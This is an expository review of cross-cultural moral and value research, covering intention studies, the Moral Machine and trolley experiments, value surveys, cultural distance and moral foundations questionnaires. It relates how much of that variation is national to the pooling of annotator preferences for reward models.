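Most Westerners find it obvious that hurting someone on purpose is worse than hurting them by accident. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether this view holds across ten societies, with 322 participants. Eight of the societies were small-scale, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community that the researchers class as Western. Participants heard short stories in which someone struck another person, poisoned a village well, took a stranger's bag or broke a food taboo. The character acted deliberately or had a motive in some versions, and acted by accident or had a reason not to do it in others. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the character deserved punishment and what others would think of the character.

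Across all the societies, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were 5 times as high when the act was intentional. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for breaking the food taboo. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Intent made no significant difference overall among the Himba of southern Africa or the people of Yasawa, an island in Fiji.

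In another set of stories, one man hit another, and his reason for doing so varied. People in virtually every society largely excused a man who struck in self-defense, or who had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. No society excused a man who hit someone because he believed, against his community's view, that hitting weak people is good for them. Insanity and honest mistakes counted heavily as excuses in Los Angeles but not at all in Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere take reasons for action into account in some way, but not to the same extent or for the same acts. Considering intentions is therefore not an accessibility universal on Norenzayan and Heine's scale, since people in different societies do not do it equally readily.

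Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, raised much the same objection as he and Baumard had to the games. He doubted that "bad person", "on purpose" and "punished" mean the same thing in all ten societies. He also noticed that Yasawans had given every act in the first set of stories the same mild judgment, and suggested that they may have thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. Barrett replied that differences of interpretation could explain some, much or even all of the variation. But the stories about excuses are evidence against the simplest form of Sperber's suspicion, because Yasawans judged a blow more leniently when the man was defending himself or fighting a fire.

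Barrett later argued against ranking cultures by how much they care about intentions. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, note that people in every society studied so far consider intentions in some situations and disregard them in others. Americans accept that a driver can get a speeding ticket without meaning to speed. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. Yet the same people distinguish firmly between breaking a neighbor's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. Barrett and Saxe also describe an experiment in which drawing people's attention to a character's thoughts changed the judgments of indigenous Fijians on Yasawa more than those of Indo-Fijians or North Americans,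 perhaps because Yasawans can consider thoughts when they judge an act but usually don't.

In the data from the ten societies, differences in how societies judged particular stories accounted for about twice as much variation as differences in the general weight they gave to intent. A developer trying to correct pooled data for culture would therefore need data on each kind of case. A general weight for each culture could be estimated from a few questions, but it would miss these differences between cases.

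*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. Annotators who share this tendency would judge the same wrong differently depending on where they live.

### Choosing who dies

The largest experiment of this kind closely resembles how preference comparisons are collected. The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and asks which they prefer. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) gathered 39.6 million choices from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine experiment*. They varied nine features of the scenes, such as the number, age, sex and social status of the potential victims and whether pedestrians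 were crossing legally. They estimated how much each feature changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over the other features.

People worldwide strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When either the young or the old had to die, people spared the young about three times in four, a 49-point advantage. Nearly 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their own age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics made much difference, and none reversed a preference.

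Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters with similar results. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women and the physically fit. All three clusters gave similar weight to sparing people who crossed legally. People in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more between victims of high and low status.

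These clusters can make countries seem to disagree more than they do. Before grouping the countries, the researchers scaled each of the nine preferences by how much countries varied on it, so a small spread counted for as much as a large one. The clusters differ in how strongly they favor the young, but that doesn't mean any of them favors the old. Of the three readings of a pooled score, the results look more like a shared structure with different weights than like opposed values.

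Even for the strong preferences, it is hard to tell a minority who always spared the old from people who did so now and then, because visitors made about 17 choices each on average and a standard session of 13 included only two that focused on age. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled out any distinction by age in such cases, so at least some people reject the majority's choice on principle.

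The website also offered three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway railroad car is about to kill five people. In Switch, a man can divert the car to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back toward the five, so they survive only because the one person's body stops the car. In Footbridge, the man can stop the car only by pushing a large person off a bridge into its path.

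Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analyzed answers from 70,000 people. On average, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. The shared order suggests a way of thinking common to these countries, but it is an order of percentages, and individuals need not share it. The 30-point gap between Switch and Footbridge could arise if three people in ten chose the sacrifice in Switch but not in Footbridge, and the other seven gave the same answer to both.

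Willingness to sacrifice one person for others varied considerably between countries. Americans were among the most willing, and people in China and Japan among the least. Willingness was higher in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three versions. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because people distrust those who would make such a sacrifice, and a bad impression does more harm where friends are hard to replace. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices in a farming population in Nicaragua, which fits this explanation poorly because small-scale societies tend to be close-knit.

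A reward model could safely pool these answers across countries to learn whether pushing someone is worse than flipping a switch, but not to learn whether to push at all. The average on that question is 51%, so even modest variation between countries puts their majorities on opposite sides, and in most countries a large minority disagrees with the majority.

### How much of the variation is cultural

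Psychological effects may vary less across societies than the studies so far suggest. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and many collaborators (2018) repeated 28 published findings, running each in about half of 125 samples that together included 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. They fixed their methods in advance so they could not pick out convenient results afterwards. Fifteen of the findings held up. The size of an effect depended more on which effect they tested than on where they tested it, and they found little difference between more and less WEIRD cultures.

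This result is a useful check on a literature that favors differences, but it contradicts Henrich and colleagues less than it seems to. Thirteen of the 28 findings did not hold up, and an effect that is absent everywhere has little room to vary. An effect is also a difference between two conditions, so it can be the same size in two countries whose people answer very differently in both. For example, one of the 28 findings was the preference for Switch over Footbridge in the trolley problem, which can be equally strong in two countries where people differ on whether to push. The most dramatic contrasts in the WEIRD review also involve foragers and subsistence farmers, and a comparison of more and less WEIRD countries may miss them.

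Experiments across societies can show that a response is not fixed by human nature, because one well-tested society that lacks it is enough. The Hadza and the Tsimane, for example, lack the tendency to make near-equal offers, which theorists once took for a human trait. But the experiments are much less suited to estimating how much of human variation is cultural. Suppose that 60% of people in half the world's countries would push the man off the footbridge, and 40% in the other half. Differences between countries would account for only 4% of the variance in answers, even though a 20-point gap looks large on a chart. The variance between countries is 0.01, while the total variance of a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly overall is 0.25. The other 96% comes from disagreement between people in the same country or inconsistency in individuals' answers.

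Barrett and colleagues' results show how much such estimates can change with the type of story people judge. Their statistical models separate variation in general harshness between societies from variation between individuals in the same society. For stories about intentions, the variance was 1.05 between societies and 0.81 between individuals, so society accounted for 57% of the total. For stories about excuses, the variances were 0.37 and 1.60, and society accounted for only 19%. Both sets of stories were judged in the same ten societies, which the researchers had picked for their diversity and not to represent the world's population.

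Online experiments reach many more countries, but not a full range of people within them. Of the roughly 20,000 trolley participants who reported demographic details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. This sample may understate the variation within each country because it leaves out most of the old, the less educated and the devout. It may also understate the differences between countries, because young graduates who play the same online games are probably more alike across countries than their compatriots are.

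## Value surveys: how much people differ within and between countries

To estimate how much of human variation lies between countries, researchers need samples that represent whole populations, and few experimenters have them. Large survey organizations do. They typically interview a thousand or so randomly chosen people in each country and ask everyone the same questions. Researchers can then split the variance of the answers into two parts:

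total variance = variance of the country averages + average variance within countries

The between-country share is the variance between countries divided by the total variance. Suppose people in two countries of equal size take a test of patience. The countries average 90 and 110, and the standard deviation within each is 30. Each average is 10 points from the overall mean of 100, so the variance between the countries is 10² = 100. The variance within them is 30² = 900. The between-country share is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

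### The Global Preference Survey

Real surveys often give figures close to this. In 2012 the polling company Gallup asked 80,000 people 12 questions about their preferences, in 76 countries with about 90% of the world's population. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) used the answers to measure six traits. The researchers had chosen the questions by testing which ones best predicted people's behavior in experiments with real stakes. To measure patience, for example, interviewers asked people to imagine choosing between money today and a larger sum in a year, then adjusted the later sum four times to find where each person would switch. The sums were scaled to typical household income in each country.

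| Trait | One of the questions | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Would you take money today or a larger sum in 12 months? | 13.5% |
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected 1,000 euros would you donate? | 12.3% |
| Returning favors | How expensive a present would you give a stranger who helped you when you were lost? | 12.0% |
| Risk taking | Would you take a sure payment or an even chance of a set prize? | 9.0% |
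| Trust | Do other people have only the best intentions? | 8.2% |
| Punishing unfairness | How willing are you to take revenge, even at a cost to yourself? | 7.0% |

On average, then, about a tenth of the variation lies between countries, and the rest is among people in the same country. The differences between countries are still real. Falk and colleagues compared all 2,850 pairs of countries and found a statistically significant difference in about 80% of them for each trait. With a thousand people per country, even a modest difference between averages is large enough to detect.

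Adding other facts about a person to their nationality does not help much. Falk and colleagues found that country, sex, age and self-rated math skill together explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, depending on the trait. Replacing country with state or province raised this to between 17% and 22%. Part of the remainder is measurement error, but a developer who recorded annotators' demographics to deal with hidden context would probably still miss most of what makes them differ.

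A demographic pattern found in some countries may not hold in others. Women were less willing than men to take risks in 95% of the countries surveyed, but patience peaked in middle age in the mostly rich members of the OECD and declined steadily with age elsewhere.

### A common ranking of values

The preferences economists measure cover only part of what people care about. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used theory of values, which he defines as desirable goals that guide people's lives across many situations. He arranges ten types of values in a circle, in this order: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people one is close to), conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself).

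Neighboring values on the circle are compatible, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone who pursues power will often have to act against universalism, and someone who craves stimulation will find tradition confining. The circle therefore has two main axes, one between concern for others and self-interest, and the other between openness to change and keeping things as they are.

Schwartz derived the ten types from needs that he thought every society must meet, but he tested the arrangement on data. Researchers asked people to rate several dozen specific values, such as honesty and wealth, and plotted the values so that those rated similarly were close together. Schwartz and Bardi report in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001) that separate analyses in 47 cultures supported the ten types, and that values added by local researchers fitted into the existing types. The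 circle probably doesn't fit equally well everywhere. Schwartz conceded in a co-written 2011 paper that it "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies", and Strack and Dobewall proposed an impartial measure to test how universal it is.

A common circle would be a clear case of a shared structure, but the weights could still differ. Schwartz and Bardi therefore asked whether people also rank the values alike. Respondents rated each value as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In 13 countries with representative or nearly representative samples, the average order was:

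1. benevolence
2. self-direction and universalism (tied)
4. security
5. conformity
6. achievement
7. hedonism
8. stimulation
9. tradition
10. power

About 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and 19,000 college students in 54 ranked the values in almost the same order. In 83% of all the samples, the average ratings correlated at 0.80 or higher with the overall averages. Values in the middle of the list can still change places when the correlation is this high. For example, the students' average ratings correlated at 0.97 with those of the representative samples, even though students ranked achievement fourth instead of sixth.

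The common ranking seems to form early. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 showed both the circle and the adult ranking in a picture-based survey. The children lived in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand, so the result is weak evidence about less Western societies.

This may be the best evidence so far for a shared core. But the ranking is based on averages, so individuals may not share it, as with the trolley problems. It also doesn't show what to do when two highly rated values conflict. For example, if a user has decided to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, benevolence may favor trying to talk them out of it, while self-direction may favor helping with the plan.

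Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined agreement on values both within and between countries. They used three sources: Schwartz's survey of students and teachers in 67 countries, a shorter questionnaire that 42,359 people answered in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey, which covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries. People widely agreed that values related to autonomy, close relationships and competence were highly important. Only conformity showed the pattern expected if culture were a system of meanings shared within countries but not between them. They concluded that culture does not determine values.

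There is no natural threshold for how large the between-country share would have to be to overturn this conclusion. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* uses personality as a benchmark, because few people think culture determines whether someone is outgoing or anxious. Among 144,857 workers from 31 language groups, language group accounted for 7% to 17% of the variance in values and 3% to 12% of the variance in personality traits. The difference was not significant, so by this standard values are not especially cultural.

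### Whether a small share makes culture unimportant

People differ mostly from their compatriots, but that does not necessarily mean culture matters little. The patience test is a good way to check. The two countries' averages are 20 points apart, or 0.67 of the standard deviation within each country. If the scores follow bell curves, the two curves overlap by about 74%. Someone guessing which of the two countries a person came from, knowing only the score, would be right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

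Suppose people take 50 such tests, each of a different trait, and the countries differ by the same amount on every one. If the results are uncorrelated within each country, the same guess, now based on all 50 tests, would be right about 99% of the time. So two countries can have distinct cultures even though they overlap heavily on any single trait. Real answers are correlated, which weakens the effect. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.1 within each country, and the same country scored higher on all of them, the success rate would fall to about 83%.

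Both results matter for pooled preference data. One preference comparison resembles one test, so an annotator's nationality will usually be a poor guide to the choice. But a reward model scores responses to thousands of kinds of prompts. If most of the annotators come from one country, many slight shifts toward that country's preferences could add up, making the trained system's responses recognizably typical of that country. Researchers can look for such shifts directly in datasets like Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in several countries.

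Imprecise measurement is also part of why the between-country shares are small. People misread questions, get tired or answer at random, and this noise inflates the variance within countries. It hardly affects the variance between countries, because it nearly cancels out in the average of a thousand people. If noise makes up 500 of the 1,000 units of variance in the patience test, the real variance is 500, and the 100 units between countries are 20% of it instead of 10%.

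Researchers estimate the noise in survey answers by asking the same people the same question twice. According to Falk and colleagues, the two answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6 for questions like theirs, so about half of the variance is noise. Correcting for this would raise the share of variance between countries in their data from 7.0%–13.5% to roughly 12%–27%. Even if the correlation were as low as 0.33, which would triple the original shares, most of the variance would still be within countries. The correction may also be too large, because it treats real changes of mind between the two interviews as noise.

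Some errors affect whole countries and do not cancel out. If people in one country tend to choose the ends of a scale, or a translator picked a stronger word, measurement invariance fails and the between-country share can come out too large. The share can also come out too small, because people often rate themselves against those around them. A patient person in a very patient country may report being average, which shrinks the measured difference between countries. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out both response styles and this reference-group effect as explanations of their results.

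A different reply is that these calculations are the wrong way to measure culture. Schwartz argued in 2014 that a society's culture is a system of values that underlies institutions such as schools, courts and workplaces and puts pressure on individuals from outside, rather than a consensus among its members. People can respond to the same pressure in different ways, so low agreement among them does not show that the pressure is weak. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, compare national culture to a gravitational field that draws individuals toward a common center. They defend the use of national averages by citing the "miracle of aggregation", in which random noise and arbitrary individual variation cancel out. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, likewise treat comparing societies and comparing individual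 minds as two research traditions with different goals.

This is a fair defense of national averages as a way to study nations. Swedish law and schooling can favor independence even though some Swedes prefer obedience. But anyone who trains a reward model on pooled data relies on the same averaging to satisfy individual users. Averaging improves the result by removing respondents' carelessness, but it also removes the wishes of a Swede who prefers obedience.

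### Cultural distance

In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) built a scale of cultural distance on the idea that many small differences can form a distinct profile. They criticize older measures for comparing only averages. For example, Brazil and Turkey score almost the same on psychologist Geert Hofstede's measure of individualism (38 and 37), but Brazilians' beliefs vary more.

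Their method comes from population genetics, where biologists use a statistic called F_ST to measure how separate two populations are. Muthukrishna and colleagues treat each survey question as a place in the genome and each possible answer as a gene variant. For one question, the distance between two countries is

F_ST = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

where H_T is the probability that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and H_g is the same probability for two people from the same country. Suppose that 70% of people say yes in one country and 30% in the other, and that the countries are equally large. Two people drawn from the combined population disagree half the time, and two compatriots disagree 42% of the time, so the distance is 0.08/0.50 = 0.16. For a yes-or-no question like this, it is the same number as the between-country share. The distance is 0 if the two countries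 answer in the same proportions, and 1 if everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no.

Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged the distances over many questions about values, beliefs and behavior from the World Values Survey. They used answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. To avoid mistaking a habit of strong language for strong belief, they merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important". Their scale therefore mostly measures whether people take opposite sides and ignores how strongly they favor one.

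| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Russia | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

WEIRD countries vary on this scale, and Norway is slightly further from the United States than Japan is. No country is more than 0.3 from either the United States or China, which Muthukrishna and colleagues take as a sign that people across cultures have more in common than not. But a low distance, like a low between-country share, can also mean that people in both countries disagree among themselves in similar proportions. If half the people in each country favored the death penalty, the distance on that question would be zero.

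The researchers also measured distances between regions of the same country. The average was 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China and 0.11 in India. Two Indian regions typically differ about as much as the United States and Japan do. The average in the European Union was 0.09. A developer who recruits annotators in one American state may get a reasonable sample of opinion across the country's regions, but one who recruits in a single Indian state would not.

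Cultural distance from the United States predicts many of the differences psychologists have documented, including individualism, extraversion and whether people return a lost wallet, while distance from China predicts far fewer. This could mean that Americans are psychologically unusual, as Henrich and colleagues argued in the WEIRD review. It could also mean that researchers, who are mostly Western, have studied whatever struck them as different from home. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that both may be true, and say that settling the question will take more diverse researchers and subjects.

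### Which values divide countries most

A single distance averages over large differences between topics. In the latest wave of the World Values Survey, which about 88,000 people in 59 countries answered, differences between countries accounted for an average of 31% of the variation in answers to questions on sexuality, 26% on religion, 17% on corruption and on migration, 13% on the economy, and 9% on science and technology. Views on the importance of religion depended heavily on country, but views on the importance of family hardly did. No question had a between-country share above 50%, so most of the variation was within countries even on the questions where countries differed most.

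The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarized such differences with two dimensions, which they used to draw a well-known map of the world's cultures. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end give great importance to religion, deference to authority and national pride. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first and are wary of outsiders, while people at the self-expression end emphasize personal freedom, tolerance and having a say in decisions. Welzel later revised the dimensions to run from sacred to secular values and from obedient to emancipative values, which favor individual freedom over the demands of the group.

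Inglehart and Welzel claimed in 2010 that differences between countries are much larger than those within them. Single questions show smaller between-country shares, partly because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions each combine several questions. Suppose five questions each have a between-country share of 25%, and the same countries score high on all five. If individuals' answers are otherwise unrelated, the share for the total score is about 63%, because the individual variation partly cancels out and the national differences add up. In practice, people who are liberal about divorce are often liberal about abortion too, so the share would be lower. Both kinds of share are valid, but predicting how a person will judge a particular reply requires the one for a single question.

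### Whether national values are drifting apart

The share of variation that lies between countries can also change over time. Many theorists expected it to fall as trade, television and rising incomes spread Western attitudes. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2022 that covered 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each of 40 questions, they calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in each wave, which would shrink over time if values were converging.

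The standard deviation between countries grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for emancipative values, rising 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia. Suppose that differences between countries initially made up 5% of the total variance in answers to a question, and that disagreement within countries stayed the same. A 141% increase in the standard deviation would multiply the variance between countries by 5.8 and raise its share of the total to about 23%.

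The exact percentages are uncertain because the survey covered far fewer countries in the 1980s than it does now. But Jackson and Medvedev found the same overall trend in a fixed group of 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. In this group, nearly all the divergence happened between the 1990s and the 2000s, and it has slowed or leveled off since.

The growing gap is mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Support for emancipative values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Wealth alone does not explain the gap. Incomes in Canada and Hong Kong doubled from about $25,000 to $50,000 per person between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both places, but it rose more in Canada, where it was already higher.

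Neighboring countries, however, have become more alike. The link between geographic closeness and similar values, measured on a scale like a correlation's, rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. Europe is a partial exception. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, found that a new cultural divide opened there between 1990 and 2014, again mostly over emancipative values.

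Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which grew in some and shrank in others. They also found that countries whose people agree more with one another tend to be further from the rest of the world. Their examples are Sweden and Norway, along with China and Ghana, where people agree on a different set of values. This may be partly arithmetic, because a country's average can be near one end of a bounded scale only if most of its people are near that end.

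Pooling can hide such changes. When interviewers first asked Australians and Pakistanis which qualities children should learn, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis mentioned obedience. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. With the two countries weighted equally, the average fell only from about 36% to 34%.

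## Moral foundations questionnaires and whether their scores can be compared

Comparing values between countries depends on people in each country reading the questions the same way. Psychologists have repeatedly tested whether they do for two questionnaires based on moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. The theory holds that the same few kinds of moral concern are available to people everywhere, but that cultures and individuals differ in how much importance they give each one.

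### The theory and its first questionnaire

Mohammad Atari and Haidt reduce the theory to four claims in an essay for the UK World Values Survey, *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*. People are born with a "first draft" of a moral mind. The culture they grow up in then edits this draft. People make moral judgments by intuition and find reasons for them afterwards. Finally, there are several kinds of moral intuition because our ancestors faced several recurring problems in living together.

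The original theory had five of these foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theorists call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, illustrate purity with an example from Richard Shweder's research in India. Brahmins considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because doing so broke the rules on "death pollution". Few Westerners would object to either. According to the theory, Westerners also have intuitions about purity, but they apply them to other things and usually give them less weight.

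In 2013 the theory's founders set out five criteria for calling a moral concern a foundation:

1. People commonly judge others by it, even when they are not involved themselves.
2. Violations provoke quick, automatic feelings.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, though it need not be universal.
4. There is evidence that people are innately prepared to acquire it.
5. Evolutionary theorists already have a good explanation for it.

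The theory's founders never insisted on five foundations, and wrote that there might turn out to be 74 or 122. The third criterion is fairly weak, because a concern could meet it and still be missing from some societies, or matter a lot in one place and hardly at all in another.

The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published in 2011, has 30 items in two parts. In one part, people rate considerations, such as whether some people were treated differently from others, by how relevant they are when deciding whether something is wrong. In the other, they say how strongly they agree with moral statements, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. Researchers have used it in hundreds of studies. In one of the best-known findings, American liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on loyalty,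 authority and purity.

The questionnaire's developers also compared people from South, East and Southeast Asia with people from Western countries. The Asian participants were more concerned about loyalty and purity, and very slightly more concerned about the other three foundations. All the differences were small, which suggested that people might differ more by politics or gender within a culture than between East and West. But every participant took the questionnaire in English on yourmorals.org, a Western academic website. Asians who do this are probably more like Westerners than their compatriots are, so the result is weak evidence about Asia as a whole.

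### What has to match before scores can be compared

Even with perfect samples, a difference in average scores could come from the questions. Psychologists usually describe an answer to a questionnaire item with a simple formula:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the researchers want to measure, such as a person's concern for purity. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait is zero, and the error is everything else that affects the answer.

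One item in the second questionnaire states that the human body should be treated like a temple. Suppose that two groups care equally about purity, with an average trait of 2, and that the loading is 0.6 in both. In the first group, "my body is a temple" is a popular saying that even people with little interest in purity will endorse, so the intercept is 2.6. In the second group the phrase sounds strange, and the intercept is 1.8. Errors cancel out over many people, so the average answers are

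first group: 2.6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.8

second group: 1.8 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.0

The groups differ by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, though they care equally about purity. If only one of the six purity items had this gap, the average of the six would differ by 0.13 points. If all six had it, the average would differ by the full 0.8 points, and adding participants would not remove the difference.

Measurement invariance has three levels. At the first, configural invariance, the same items group into the same factors in every country. If the purity items form a group in one country but split up in another, there is no common trait to compare. At the second, metric invariance, the loadings are also equal across countries. If an item's loading is instead 0.6 in one country and 0.2 in another, two people who are one unit apart in their concern for purity would answer 0.6 points apart in the first country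 and 0.2 in the second. At the third, scalar invariance, the intercepts are equal too.

Researchers usually test each level by forcing the relevant numbers to be equal across groups and checking whether the formula then fits the answers much worse. *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory*, lecture notes on moral psychology, points out that claims like "conservatives put more weight on purity than liberals" compare averages, so they need all three levels.

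### How the first questionnaire fared

The first questionnaire seldom reached the third level. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, tested a 20-item short form in 30 societies. They found the same five factors in WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies, but the loadings differed between the two groups, so the questionnaire met only the first level.

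When Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier (2020) tested the short form in 27 countries, the five-factor model gave mathematically impossible results in most of them, according to *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, which tested Dutch translations. The factors were so highly correlated that five were too many for the data. Atari and colleagues report that Iurino and Saucier concluded that scores on the short form could not be meaningfully compared across countries. Their results conflict with the earlier finding on the number of factors, perhaps because Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz compared two large groups of societies, which is an easier test than fitting the model to one country at a time with a few hundred students in each.

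*Foundations of morality in Iran* (Atari, Graham and Dehghani, 2020) found that the questionnaire failed at all three levels in a comparison of Iranians with Americans. Some items were hard to translate, including one about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural". The paper's qualitative research also suggested an additional foundation, which Iranians call *qeirat* and which involves guarding and protecting female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the country. Nobody could have discovered it from answers to the original questionnaire, which can reveal only the concerns its items cover.

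Comparisons within one country can fail too. *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory* lists a study of Black and White Americans in which loadings matched but intercepts did not, and another that found a lack of invariance between social classes in Sweden. The Dutch short form did not allow comparisons between men and women, although several studies found that the full questionnaire did. A developer who recruits all annotators in one country therefore can't assume that they understand moral language the same way.

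### The second questionnaire

Atari and colleagues responded to these failures by writing a new questionnaire. They started with 116 statements and cut them to 50 using data from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. After testing the 50 in 19 more countries, they cut another 14, leaving 36, six for each foundation. They also dropped the questions about relevance, which had confused some researchers, and a purity question that mentioned God, because it partly measured whether people were religious. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). The project covered 25 populations in all.

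The researchers also split fairness into two foundations. Equality is concern that people receive equal treatment and outcomes, while proportionality is concern that they receive what their effort or contribution deserves. The old fairness score could hide large differences between the two. In the first round of the project, 494 Americans and 346 Indians had nearly the same average fairness score, 3.59 and 3.56. But in a supplement, Atari and colleagues report that Indians agreed much more that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money (3.40 against 2.43), and also agreed more that people who work harder should end up richer (3.84 against 3.35). The Indians rated a statement about admiring people who relieve suffering slightly lower than the Americans did, so they weren't simply agreeing more with everything.

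In the main study, 3,902 people from 19 countries answered the questionnaire in their own country's language. The researchers set quotas so that each sample of about 205 people would reflect the country's mix of ages and sexes. The six factors appeared in all 19 countries. The correlation between equality and proportionality averaged only 0.21 and ranged from roughly zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, so people who wanted equal outcomes did not tend to care less about merit.

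With 19 countries and 36 statements, some intercepts are bound to differ, so a test that requires them all to be equal will almost certainly fail. Atari and colleagues therefore used a newer technique, the alignment method. It fits the formula separately in each country, then searches for the country averages that leave most of the loadings and intercepts nearly equal and only a few very different. Researchers then count the loadings and intercepts that still stand out. By a common rule of thumb, the averages are comparable if these make up no more than 25% of the total.

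Loadings were almost the same everywhere, but intercepts varied more. The between-country shares in the table come from each country's published averages and standard deviations.

| Foundation | One of the six statements | Intercepts that stood out | Between-country share | Lowest and highest country averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain." | 5.3% | 14% | Japan 3.03, Egypt 4.38 |
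| Equality | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." | 21.9% | 10% | Japan 2.27, Egypt 3.56 |
| Proportionality | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." | 11.4% | 14% | Japan 3.14, Egypt 4.37 |
| Loyalty | "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon." | 24.6% | 18% | Japan 2.66, Egypt 4.42 |
| Authority | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." | 16.7% | 17% | Japan 2.67, Nigeria 4.21 |
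| Purity | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." | 39.5% | 30% | Ireland 2.51, Egypt 4.19 |

Five foundations passed, but purity failed. Loyalty passed narrowly, since one more deviant intercept out of 114 would have put it over the limit. Much of the trouble with purity came from Argentina and Chile, and its worst statement was about treating the body like a temple. In the combined data, this statement was more closely related to authority than to purity, so many people may understand it as a call for obedience or tradition.

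Purity is also the foundation on which countries seem to differ most. Its between-country share of 30% is far above the 7% to 13.5% in the Global Preference Survey, partly because the purity score combines six statements. Purity also correlated most strongly with cultural distance from the United States, at 0.43, compared with 0.25 for loyalty and less than 0.2 for the others. Some of the difference is surely real, since it would be surprising if wording alone explained why Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and nonreligious people 2.45. But its size is uncertain, and religion is hard to separate from nationality and language because most of the Muslims in the study lived in four Arabic-speaking countries.

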